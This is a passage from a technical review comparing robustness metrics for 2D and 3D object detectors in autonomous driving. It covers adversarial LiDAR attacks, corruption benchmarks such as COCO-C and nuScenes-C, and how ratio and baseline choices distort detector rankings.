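B appears much less robust than A, although both find the same six cars after the attack and B finds two more without the attack. Any rate based on a detector's own clean output has this bias. In Hi-ALPS, the two detectors also receive different inputs, because a car that only B finds remains unaltered in A's test. Even when both detectors find a car, slightly different boxes lead to different outer points and a different centre.

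An evaluator could alter every annotated object in the same way and give all detectors the same scans. The evaluator could then compute FN_ASR over only the objects that every detector finds in the clean scan. This would make the comparison fairer but would exclude many of the difficult objects.

### Where the mAP ratio comes from

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari cite *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) for the mAP ratio. Zhang, Hou and Yuan define it as "the ratio of IoU" on attacked and clean scans, which would measure how well the boxes fit, but their figures are clearly ratios of mAP. Under one attack, the mAP of PointPillars falls from 67.22% to 4.89%, a ratio of 7.3%. The ratio is 7.28% in their table but 72.82% in their text, apparently a misprint that makes one of the weakest results look fairly robust.

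Their attacks use the detector's internal calculations to choose which points to change. These are the mAP ratios on KITTI for the five detectors that also appear in Hi-ALPS:

| Detector | Points shifted by up to 10 cm | 2% of the scan's points removed | 164 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-A² | 75.11% | 64.54% | 92.58% |
| SECOND | 70.80% | 67.92% | 85.50% |
| PV-RCNN | 49.80% | 63.21% | 90.56% |
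| PointRCNN | 14.44% | 68.49% | 72.86% |
| PointPillars | 7.28% | 65.14% | 89.80% |

PointRCNN, one of the most robust detectors in Hi-ALPS, fails almost completely when an optimised attack shifts the points. A detector's resistance to simple alterations is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to an attacker who knows the detector.

The amounts of change are hard to compare between the studies because Hi-ALPS removes a share of the points on each object, while Zhang, Hou and Yuan remove a share of the whole scan. For example, removing 2% of a 20,000-point scan takes away 400 points. If all 400 come from objects that have 1,000 points in total, the objects lose 40% of their points.

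The ratio can also exceed 100%, although Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari give its range as 0 to 1. One attack raised SECOND's ratio to 103.19%. SECOND divides space into small cells and averages the points in each. The attack calculates its shifts for the original cells, but some points then cross into neighbouring cells, where the calculation no longer applies. When Zhang, Hou and Yuan reversed the direction of the attack's shifts, the ratio fell to 85.74%.

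Even with the improved attack, shifts designed for SECOND reduced its ratio only to 70.80%, while shifts designed for PointRCNN reduced it to 49.77%. An attacker with full access to SECOND could use either, so the 70.80% figure overstates its robustness. Zhang, Hou and Yuan therefore decline to conclude that detectors of this type are more robust.

### Counting errors against a clean baseline

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D, on nuScenes and Waymo. They report the relative drop in AP, which is 1 minus the robustness ratio, and the relative drop in average confidence. For cars in nuScenes, the drops in AP and confidence were:

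| Detector | Points added | Points shifted | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 85.4% / 42.2% | 10.0% / 18.7% | 25.9% / 5.9% |
| PillarNeSt | 32.2% / 4.6% | 20.2% / 6.4% | 24.6% / 1.3% |
| CenterPoint | 3.9% / 6.2% | 65.5% / 41.8% | 15.1% / 2.5% |
| FocalFormer3D | 7.8% / 17.7% | 38.9% / 59.2% | 20.6% / 2.5% |

PointPillars is the weakest of the four when the attacker adds points and the strongest when the attacker shifts them. Under shifted points, CenterPoint loses more AP than FocalFormer3D but less confidence. Removing points lowers AP much more than confidence. This would happen if confidence were averaged over only the surviving detections, because lost objects would then not lower the average.

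A detector with a small relative drop can still be less accurate than one with a larger drop. On clean nuScenes scans, PointPillars has an mAP of 35.9 and FocalFormer3D has 70.5. If the drops for shifted points applied to mAP as a whole, PointPillars would fall to 32 and FocalFormer3D to 43.

To separate misses from false objects, Chandorkar and colleagues measured how each detector's average numbers of false negatives and false positives changed from clean data to attacked data. This avoids much of the distortion in the clean Hi-ALPS figures, because if a detector always reports seven unlabelled cars, they appear in both the clean and attacked counts and cancel out. The attacks mostly increased misses. However, as with false obstacles on road posters, a net change can hide errors that replace each other.

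Chandorkar and colleagues also propose a new ASR, which counts only objects that the detector found in the clean scan. An attack succeeds if the detector mislabels the object or its confidence falls below 0.15. They argue that existing success rates are inflated because they include objects missed on clean data, but some earlier work already excluded these objects. Tu and colleagues did so in 2021, as did Hi-ALPS and *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024), which simulates water mist and smoke. On Waymo, the new ASR differs from what Chandorkar and colleagues call the standard ASR by at most 0.02, so the correction matters little there.

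The choice of threshold has a modest effect in tests by Chandorkar and colleagues. For shifted points, the average ASR is 70.2% at a threshold of 0.15 and 74.2% at 0.25. They prefer 0.15 because planning software often accepts detections with scores as low as 0.10 or 0.15. A car with a stricter threshold would lose more objects than the ASR at 0.15 indicates.

They also conclude that the detectors resist black-box attacks, because the one they tested, LiDAttack, usually lowered AP by less than 2.6%. But Hi-ALPS requires no knowledge of the detector's internals either, and at level 5 it cut the mAP of PointPillars by more than half. LiDAttack keeps its changes small to avoid notice, whereas Hi-ALPS alters up to half of an object's points. LiDAttack's weak result therefore applies to small, concealed changes, not to black-box attacks in general.

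## Fog, snow, blur and noise: the ratio of corrupted to clean precision

Researchers who study weather, blur and sensor noise usually report a robustness ratio instead of a success rate. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) introduced the procedure that became standard in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They digitally corrupted the test images of three datasets and measured what fraction of its average precision each detector kept.

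### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Michaelis and colleagues took their corruptions from ImageNet-C, a test for image classifiers, and adapted them to images of any size:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

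Each corruption has five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). Applying every corruption at every severity to the whole test set produces 75 degraded copies of it, or 375,000 images for COCO's 5,000 validation images. The other two datasets are PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The degraded versions are called COCO-C, PASCAL-C and Cityscapes-C.

The main score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC), and dividing it by the clean score gives the relative performance under corruption (rPC):

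mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

rPC = mPC / P_clean

Here P(c, s) is the detector's score on images with corruption c at severity s. On COCO and Cityscapes, the score is mAP averaged over COCO's ten IoU thresholds, and on PASCAL VOC it is mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. rPC is the same kind of ratio as the mAP ratio in Hi-ALPS, but with corruptions instead of altered laser points.

### Why the ranking uses mPC

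A poor detector can have a high ratio, as PointPillars did under shifted laser points, so Michaelis and colleagues had good reason to rank detectors by mPC. They also require the clean score and rPC, which help show whether a higher mPC comes from better detection overall or from a smaller loss under corruption.

Their own attempt to make a detector more robust illustrates the problem. They used a program that keeps the content of a photograph but replaces its textures with those of a randomly chosen painting. The idea is that a detector trained on such "stylised" images will rely less on texture and more on shape. They trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary images, on stylised images and on both together:

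| Dataset | Training images | Clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| COCO | stylised | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| COCO | both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |
| PASCAL VOC | ordinary | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| PASCAL VOC | stylised | 68.0 | 50.0 | 73.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 69.9% |
| Cityscapes | ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Cityscapes | stylised | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
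| Cityscapes | both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

On COCO, the detector trained only on stylised images has the best ratio but the worst scores on both clean and corrupted images. The detector trained on both stylised and unstylised images has the highest mPC on all three datasets.

How much the combined training helps depends on the share of images that are corrupted. On COCO, it gains 2.2 points on corrupted images but loses 1.7 on clean ones, so it raises the average score only if more than 44% of the images are corrupted. On Cityscapes, it gains 5.0 points and loses 0.1, so it raises the average if at least 2% are corrupted.

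### The same loss, a better ratio

Even among detectors with ordinary training, the ratio depends strongly on the clean score. These are the results of Michaelis and colleagues on COCO:

| Detector and backbone | Clean | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 (32x4d) | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 55.5% |
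| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 50.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade, ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

All four versions of Faster R-CNN lose about 18 points. The ratio still rises from 50.2% to 56.6%, because 18 points are a smaller share of a larger score. If corruption always costs d points, then

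rPC = (P_clean − d) / P_clean = 1 − d / P_clean

With d = 18, the formula gives 50.4% for a clean score of 36.3 and 56.4% for 41.3, almost exactly the measured ratios. For Hybrid Task Cascade, the best detector in the table, it gives 64.4%, and the measured ratio is 64.7%. This detector and Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 lose about the same number of points under corruption, but Hybrid Task Cascade's higher ratio makes it look much more robust.

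Michaelis and colleagues found this fixed penalty across backbones for every type of corruption except blur. It does not hold for Cascade R-CNN, which has the same ResNet-50 backbone as the weakest Faster R-CNN but a more elaborate head, the part of the network that turns image features into boxes and labels. Cascade R-CNN scores higher than that Faster R-CNN on both clean and corrupted images (20.1 against 18.2 on corrupted images), but its ratio is slightly lower. The detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone all keep about half of their clean score, so corruption lowers their scores by a fixed share rather than a fixed number of points.

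Detectors with similar clean scores are easier to compare. Cascade R-CNN scores 40.4 on clean images and 20.1 on corrupted ones, while Faster R-CNN with the smaller ResNeXt-101 backbone scores 40.1 and 22.3. The better backbone therefore adds about two points under corruption beyond its gain on clean images. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a better head cannot recover information that the backbone has lost.

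A later study of image classifiers fits this explanation. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the internal features of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, change when noise or fog is added to an image. A smaller share of features stays nearly the same in the deeper layers than in the early ones, so the last layers have less reliable information to use.

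### The same clean score, a different dataset

Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 scores nearly the same on clean images from COCO (36.3) and Cityscapes (36.4). Under corruption, it scores 18.2 on COCO and 12.2 on Cityscapes, which gives ratios of 50.2% and 33.4%, a difference that isn't due to the clean scores.

Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes. A blur that spreads each point over ten pixels barely affects a car 300 pixels wide, but it can erase a pedestrian 15 pixels wide. But the two detectors were also trained on different images and had to find different classes, so the gap does not isolate the effect of object size.

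The 60.4% ratio on PASCAL VOC is not comparable with either, because the lenient IoU threshold of 0.5 does not penalize a slightly misplaced box.

### Why severity 3 is not one dose

A severity of 3 means the third of five settings that someone chose for a particular corruption. It has no unit that would make fog comparable with noise. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured on COCO images how strong each setting is. One of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), depends on how far the pixel values move:

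PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / typical pixel change)

Another, LPIPS, compares features that a neural network extracts from the clean and the corrupted image. A low PSNR and a high LPIPS both indicate a strong corruption. At severity 3, they obtained these values, from which the formula gives the approximate pixel change:

| Corruption | PSNR | Pixel change, out of 255 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 12.3 dB | 62 | 0.311 |
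| Gaussian noise | 15.8 dB | 41 | 0.513 |
| Defocus blur | 22.2 dB | 20 | 0.428 |
| JPEG compression | 26.7 dB | 12 | 0.286 |

Fog is the strongest of the four corruptions when measured by pixel change, but Gaussian noise is the strongest when measured by LPIPS. If a detector scores 25 in fog and 15 in noise, both at severity 3, it may be more robust to fog, or the noise may have corrupted the images more strongly.

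The steps between severities also differ across corruptions. From severity 1 to 5, the typical pixel change rises from about 19 to 75 for Gaussian noise, but only from 51 to 66 for fog. Elastic distortion is stronger at severity 2 than at severity 5 by both measures. Corruptions with the same name can also differ in strength. At severity 1, the Gaussian blur from ImageNet-C visibly changes an image, while a function of the same name from image-quality research leaves it unchanged.

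Giving every corruption the same PSNR would not equalise their effect on a detector. On PASCAL-C, Michaelis and colleagues found that corruptions with larger pixel changes tended to do slightly less damage. Fog and brightness alter the whole image but leave local structure mostly intact, while impulse noise changes few pixels but harms detection drastically. The correlation between pixel change and rPC was only 0.45, which could be due to chance with 15 corruptions.

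Elastic distortion also moves objects within the image without moving the human-drawn boxes. If a car's box is 100 pixels wide and the distortion shifts the car 20 pixels sideways, a predicted box that fits the car's new position exactly has an IoU of 0.67 with the old box and fails six of COCO's ten thresholds. Becker and colleagues therefore warn that the measured loss partly reflects misplaced annotations.

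### What the average hides

Detectors with the same mPC can differ at every severity. Michaelis and colleagues also tested their three versions of Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog to the Cityscapes images. Severity is measured by a physical quantity, the attenuation coefficient β. About 78% of the light from an object 50 metres away reaches the camera directly at β = 0.005 per metre, and about 37% at β = 0.02 per metre.

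| Training images | No fog | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 | Mean in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 | 24.7 |
| Stylised | 28.5 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 22.5 | 24.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 26.2 | 29.4 |

On average, ordinary and stylised training work almost equally well in fog. But the detector with ordinary training leads by 4.0 points in the lightest fog and trails by 3.8 in the densest. Ordinary training is therefore the better choice for a car that will stop in dense fog anyway, and stylised training is better for one that has to drive through it.

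Weighting the 15 corruptions equally is also a choice. Fog, snow and frost together determine a fifth of the mPC, as do the three types of noise. Rain and darkness are not included. A detector that scores 25 on twelve corruptions and 0 on the three types of noise has an mPC of 20, the same as one that scores 20 on all 15.

Averages over classes can also hide dangerous differences. In *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving*, Khandal and Vidyarthi (2021) added fog, sun flare and snow at three intensities to KITTI images and ran YOLOv3 on them. In medium fog, the mAP was 0.39, but AP was 0.79 for cars, 0.63 for pedestrians and 0.22 for trucks. In snow, each class's AP was the same at low and medium intensity, so the medium setting apparently added nothing to the test. The mAP was 0.89 at both intensities and fell to 0.60 at high intensity.

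Their scores are probably too high overall. They trained the detector on 7,481 images, the same number that KITTI publishes labels for, so the test images were probably among them. They also add up the scores for the three intensities instead of averaging them, so their final score of 1.75 is out of a possible 3 and corresponds to a mean mAP of 0.58.

Papers can report mPC averaged over different sets of corruptions. *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a benchmark for surveillance cameras, uses only four: Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and elastic distortion. Its mPC values can't be compared with values averaged over all 15 corruptions, even for the same detector and images.

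### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

Michaelis and colleagues do not allow developers to train on any of the 15 test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to show how a detector copes with conditions its developers did not foresee. They provide four other corruptions for adjusting a detector during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation.

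Suppose a detector scores 40 on clean images and has an mPC of 20. If its developers train it on the three types of noise and raise its score on each from 10 to 30, its mPC rises to 24 and its rPC from 50% to 60%, even though it is no better in fog or snow. This example is realistic, because earlier research that Michaelis and colleagues cite found that networks trained on one corruption did not improve on others.

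Khandal and Vidyarthi kept corrupted images out of training for a related reason. If detectors are trained on different corruptions, a comparison mostly shows which detector's training corruptions were most like those in the test.

The rule is unclear in some cases. Gaussian blur is allowed during development, but it resembles the defocus blur in the test. Some detectors' standard training also includes random changes of brightness and colour, which overlap with the brightness and contrast corruptions. The method of Yang, Shi and colleagues compares a network's features on clean and corrupted copies of images during training and favours the parts of the network that change least. They report that it helps whichever alterations they use for the comparison, but for a fair test, those alterations must not be among the 15 test corruptions.

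### Real weather and night

Synthetic corruptions are useful for driving only if they predict how detectors perform in real conditions. Michaelis and colleagues checked this with BDD100K, a collection of driving videos with labels for weather and time of day. They trained Faster R-CNN on images taken in clear weather and tested it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy scenes. In a separate experiment, they trained it on daytime images and tested it by day and at night:

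| Training images | Clear | Rain | Snow | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.8 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 21.5 |
| Stylised | 20.9 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 24.0 | 16.8 |
| Both | 27.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.0 | 22.5 |

Rain had little effect, probably because many of the images labelled rainy show only wet roads. Snow reduced the score of the detector with ordinary training to 85% of its clear-weather value, and night reduced it to 72% of its daytime value. Both ratios are much higher than the 33.4% on Cityscapes-C, which averages over much harsher conditions. BDD100K had only 13 usable foggy images, too few to test the effect of fog.

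Unlike a ratio from synthetic corruptions, a ratio from real weather also reflects differences between scenes, because the snowy images show different streets from the clear ones, with different numbers of cars and pedestrians. The two detectors trained on stylised images scored slightly better in rain than in clear weather, which suggests that the rainy scenes may have been easier.

Training on both ordinary and stylised images helped in real snow and at night, as it had on the synthetic corruptions, but by only 0.6 points in snow and 1.0 at night. Michaelis and colleagues take this as evidence that synthetic and natural robustness are connected. The evidence is thin because it comes from one detector with three kinds of training, and the results from training only on stylised images partly contradict it. That training gave a higher mPC than ordinary training on Cityscapes-C, but scores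 about 5 points lower in real snow and at night.

### Effective robustness

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, use a measure that is meant to remove the influence of clean accuracy. Effective robustness is the part of a detector's score on altered data that exceeds what its clean score predicts. Their test set contains 6,782 images from the internet that show COCO's classes in bad weather or as paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handmade objects. To obtain the prediction, they fitted a straight line to the results of 11 established detectors:

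Effective robustness = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO

Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 scores 37.4 on COCO, so the line predicts 16.8 on COCO-O. The detector actually scores 16.4, so its effective robustness is −0.4. Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, scores higher on both COCO (44.5) and COCO-O (18.5), but the line predicts 20.0 on COCO-O, so its effective robustness is lower, at −1.5.

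The formula has no constant term, however, and can be rewritten as

Effective robustness = mAP on COCO × (ratio − 0.45)

where the ratio is mAP on COCO-O divided by mAP on COCO. A detector therefore has positive effective robustness whenever it keeps more than 45% of its clean score. If the altered data cost every detector the same number of points, as with the Faster R-CNN backbones, this version would still favour detectors with high clean scores. A line with a constant term could correct for that.

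The choice of reference detectors can matter even more. The COCO-C results of Michaelis and colleagues suggest two different lines. The detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone keep half of their clean score, and the versions of Faster R-CNN lose 18 points. Depending on the line, the effective robustness on COCO-C would be:

| Detector and backbone | Expected: half the clean score | Expected: clean score minus 18 |
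|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | −0.1 | −2.3 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | +7.4 | +0.1 |

Hybrid Task Cascade is either exceptionally robust or exactly as robust as expected, depending on which detectors define the line. Effective robustness is therefore meaningful only relative to those detectors, and the slope of 0.45 applies only to COCO-O.

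COCO-O is also limited as a test for driving because only one of its six groups of images shows bad weather. Mao and colleagues conclude that transformer-based detectors are less robust than older designs. DETR, for example, has an effective robustness of −1.8. But on the weather images it scores 30.0, compared with 27.8 for Cascade R-CNN, which has the same backbone and a clean score only 1.7 points lower. DETR falls behind on the other five groups, which include images such as tattoos and matter less for driving.

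EVA, a very large model, has the highest effective robustness, +28.9, scoring 64.2 on COCO and 57.8 on COCO-O. Mao and colleagues caution that detectors trained on image collections as large as EVA's may already have seen pictures similar to the test images. Their high effective robustness may then reflect familiarity with the test conditions, as it would for a detector trained on the test corruptions.

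### YOLOv9 to YOLOv11 and RT-DETR

More recent detectors also lose precision as corruption increases. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR on corrupted COCO images. The mAP of all four fell steadily and similarly from severity 1 to 5. YOLOv10, which the researchers also tested on each corruption separately, lost much more precision to some corruptions than to others.

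These results appear as curves and colour maps instead of mPC and rPC values, so they cannot be compared precisely with the 50.2% of Faster R-CNN. The procedure also differs, because in the test of all four detectors each image receives only one corruption, which stays the same at every severity. The mAP of such a mixture of corruptions is not the mean of the separate mAP values, because AP ranks the detections from all images together. If noise lowers the confidence of correct detections in noisy images below that of false detections in foggy images, the mixture scores worse than either corruption would alone.

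*YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) compares several YOLO versions and reports that they did best on COCO images with altered brightness or mild blur. In ImageNet-C, brightness at severity 3 changes a typical pixel by about 58 of 255 steps, almost as much as fog does. If the distortions in this comparison were similar, its result would be another case where a large change in pixels does little harm.

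In their taxonomy study, Becker and colleagues ran YOLOv10 on 59 kinds of degradation from three sources. At the same nominal severity, the corruptions from ImageNet-C generally did more damage than the 24 distortions from image-quality research. Their explanation is that the ImageNet-C corruptions are stress tests, whereas the image-quality distortions are meant to look gradually worse to people. But by their PSNR measurements, five of the 24 distortions leave the image practically unchanged at every severity. A detector should lose little or no performance on these five, so including them in an average would make it look more robust.

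Both studies by this group count every detection with a confidence above 0.001. Driving software would discard most of these, so the curves may understate how many objects a car would miss in fog.

The main aim of the study of the four detectors was to build an alarm that recognises when an image is too degraded to trust. The YOLOv10 version scored a corrupted image at severity 5 higher than a clean one in 97% of comparisons. The figure was 69% for photographs of real heavy snow and 77% for those of dense fog. Adding synthetic weather to the alarm's training raised these to 72% and 82%, still well below the 97% for synthetic corruptions.

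## Corruption error relative to a baseline: the nuScenes-C benchmarks

A robustness ratio compares a detector's score on corrupted data with its own score on clean data. Corruption error compares the detector's score on corrupted data with that of a baseline detector on the same data. Benchmarks for 3D detectors often report both measures, which can rank the same detectors differently.

### The nuScenes detection score

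In *nuScenes* (2019), Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues designed the nuScenes detection score (NDS) for 3D detectors that estimate an object's position, size, orientation, speed and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing). Half of the score comes from mAP and half from the accuracy of these estimates.

For this mAP, a detection matches an object of the same class if the centres of their boxes, seen from above, are within a set distance of each other. AP is the average over four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres), and mAP is the mean over ten classes. Caesar and colleagues preferred distance to IoU because a small shift can reduce the IoU of a thin object to zero. If a pedestrian's box is 0.5 metres wide and the detector places it 0.6 metres to the side, the IoU is 0, but the detection still matches at three of the four limits.

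The other half of the score comes from five average errors, which cover only detections within 2 metres of a real object:

| Error | Measured as |
|---|---|
| Position | distance between the centres, in metres |
| Size | 1 − IoU after aligning the two boxes |
| Orientation | angle between the boxes, in radians |
| Velocity | difference in metres per second |
| Attributes | share of wrong attributes |

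NDS = (5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10

The camera-based detector DETR3D, for example, has an mAP of 0.347 on clean data and errors of 0.765, 0.268, 0.392, 0.875 and 0.211, in the table's order. Its NDS is (1.734 + 2.490) / 10 = 0.422.

Two detectors with nearly the same mAP can have quite different NDS values. Caesar and colleagues report an mAP of 30.5% for PointPillars, which uses LiDAR, and 30.4% for MonoDIS, which uses a camera, but their NDS values are 45.3% and 38.4%. Much of the gap comes from velocity, where the average error is 0.32 m/s for PointPillars and 1.55 m/s for MonoDIS. Errors above 1 count as 1, so doubling MonoDIS's velocity error would not lower its NDS.

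### Eight corruptions and two measures

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, present RoboBEV, a benchmark for detectors that combine the images from several cameras into one view of the surroundings from above. They applied eight corruptions to the nuScenes validation images and named the result nuScenes-C:

| Group | Corruptions |
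|---|---|
| Light and weather | brightness, darkness, fog, snow |
| Image quality | motion blur, fewer colours |
| Missing images | camera crash, lost frames |

Each corruption has three severity levels. A camera crash, for instance, removes two, four or five of the car's six cameras. The validation set contains 6,019 labelled moments, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). With six cameras, eight corruptions and three severity levels, the total is 866,736 images.

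To calculate corruption error (CE), Xie and colleagues treat 1 − NDS as a detector's error and divide it by the error of DETR3D, their baseline. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over corruptions:

CE = Σ (1 − NDS) over the three severities / the same sum for the baseline

mCE = mean of CE over the eight corruptions

Their second measure, the resilience rate (RR), is a robustness ratio like the rPC of Michaelis and colleagues, but with NDS as the score:

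RR = mean NDS over the three severities / clean NDS

mRR = mean of RR over the eight corruptions

A low mCE and a high mRR are good. DETR3D has an mCE of 100% by definition.

The two measures can rank the same two detectors differently. Suppose a corruption reduces the baseline's NDS from 0.42 to 0.30 and a candidate's from 0.50 to 0.32. The candidate's corruption error is 0.68/0.70 = 97%, slightly better than the baseline's 100%, because its score under corruption is higher. But its resilience rate is 0.32/0.50 = 64%, below the baseline's 0.30/0.42 = 71%, because it loses a larger share of its clean score.

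The disagreement arises because the formula for mCE doesn't contain the clean score. Like mPC, mCE measures accuracy on corrupted images, but relative to another detector, although Xie and colleagues describe it as a measure of relative robustness.

### Who leads on each measure

These are results for seven of the 22 detectors for which Xie and colleagues list both measures by corruption, with each detector's rank among the 22:

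| Detector | Clean NDS | mCE | Rank by mCE | mRR | Rank by mRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLOFusion (fusion) | 0.538 | 92.9% | 1 | 64.5% | 9 |
| PolarFormer (ResNet-101) | 0.460 | 96.1% | 2 | 70.9% | 1 |
| BEVFormer (base) | 0.517 | 98.0% | 3 | 60.4% | 13 |
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 100.0% | 9 | 70.8% | 2 |
| Sparse4D | 0.544 | 100.0% | 10 | 55.0% | 17 |
| BEVerse (Swin-T) | 0.467 | 110.7% | 17 | 48.6% | 21 |
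| BEVDet (tiny) | 0.404 | 116.5% | 22 | 46.3% | 22 |

PolarFormer does well and BEVDet (tiny) badly on both mCE and mRR, but the order in between changes a lot. DETR3D and Sparse4D are a real case of the disagreement in the constructed example. Both average an NDS of about 0.30 on corrupted images, so their mCE is almost the same. But Sparse4D scores much higher on clean images, so it loses a larger share of its score under corruption and ranks 15 places behind DETR3D by mRR.

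Differences in mCE look small because the baseline, DETR3D, already has large errors, between 0.60 and 0.81 across the corruptions. A detector that found nothing would have an NDS of 0 and an error of 1 under every corruption, but its mCE would be only 144%. BEVDet (tiny)'s mCE is 16% higher than DETR3D's, while its average NDS on corrupted images is 38% lower (0.187 against 0.299).

The averages also hide weaknesses to particular corruptions. SOLOFusion (fusion), which combines images from many earlier moments, has the best mCE, but it does worse than DETR3D in darkness and snow and keeps only 26% of its clean NDS in snow. BEVerse (Swin-T) keeps 65% of its NDS when frames are missing, the best result of all 22 detectors, but only 13% in darkness.

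BEVDet, BEVDepth and BEVerse estimate the depth of each pixel and use it to place objects. Xie and colleagues attribute these detectors' poor results largely to depth estimation. In BEVDepth, snow and darkness distorted the estimated depth most and caused the largest losses of NDS. However, most of these detectors received images of 704 × 256 pixels, while DETR3D received 1600 × 900. Most also did not start from a network already trained for 3D detection. When the researchers pretrained one version of BEVDet this way, its mRR rose from 53% to 56%, although its clean NDS fell slightly. Pretraining therefore explains part of the gap, and image size may explain more of it.

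NDS can also make a detector look more resilient than it is, because half of the score depends only on the objects the detector still finds. Xie and colleagues tested TransFusion, which uses cameras and LiDAR, after removing all laser points outside a 90° sector in front of the car. It kept only 5% of its mAP (which fell from 0.645 to 0.034) but 50% of its NDS (from 0.689 to 0.347). Presumably most of the objects it still found were in front of the car, where it could still estimate their positions and sizes well.

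The same happened with real images. FCOS3D, a camera-based detector trained on daytime images, had an NDS of 0.387 by day and 0.085 at night, a ratio of 22%. Its mAP ratio was again only 5%. Both ratios come from the same images, so the difference is due to the choice of score.

### Changing the baseline

Xie and colleagues note that any detector can serve as the baseline. The choice affects more than the scale, because it also changes how much each corruption counts. If E is a detector's error under one corruption and B the baseline's error, then

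mCE = (1/8) Σ E/B

Each error therefore has a weight of 1/B, so a corruption counts for more if the baseline's error on it is low. DETR3D's error is 0.60 for brightness and 0.81 for snow. Losing 0.1 of NDS in bright images raises a detector's CE for brightness by 0.1/0.60 = 17 percentage points, while the same loss in snow raises its CE for snow by only 12 points.

Changing the baseline reverses the order of two detectors in RoboBEV. With DETR3D as the baseline, BEVDepth has an mCE of 110.0% and BEVerse (Swin-T) has 110.7%, so BEVDepth is slightly better. Dividing by BEVerse's corruption errors instead gives BEVerse an mCE of 100% and BEVDepth 100.1%, so BEVerse is slightly better.

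Three corruptions account for most of the change. The last two columns show BEVDepth's lead in CE, in percentage points, with a minus sign where BEVerse leads:

| Corruption | NDS, BEVDepth | NDS, BEVerse | Lead, DETR3D as baseline | Lead, BEVerse as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.18 | 0.06 | 16.1 | 12.4 |
| Lost frames | 0.21 | 0.30 | −12.1 | −12.9 |
| Camera crash | 0.26 | 0.32 | −7.6 | −8.0 |

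BEVerse almost fails in darkness, so its error there is close to 1. Using it as the baseline gives darkness less weight, and BEVDepth loses much of its advantage. Any corruption that the baseline handles very badly therefore counts for less in every comparison.

If BEVDepth is the baseline instead, BEVerse has an mCE of 100.4%. Each detector is therefore slightly worse than the other when the other is the baseline. This can happen because mCE averages ratios. If one detector has twice the other's error under one corruption and half of it under another, the mean ratio is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, whichever detector is the baseline. Using the geometric mean of the eight ratios would avoid the problem, because changing the baseline would then change every detector's result by the same factor.

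These differences are very small. SOLOFusion (fusion) has a lower error than BEVDet (tiny) under all eight corruptions, so BEVDet (tiny) would not rank first under any baseline. But a difference of less than one percentage point in mCE is not good evidence that one detector is more robust than another.

For a detector with several sensors, a useful baseline is the same design without the corrupted sensor. BEVFusion has an NDS of 0.714 with LiDAR and clean camera images and 0.679 with LiDAR and dark images, which gives a resilience rate of 95%. The LiDAR-only version scores 0.693, so adding dark camera images lowers the score despite the high resilience rate.

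### Another nuScenes-C and other corruption errors

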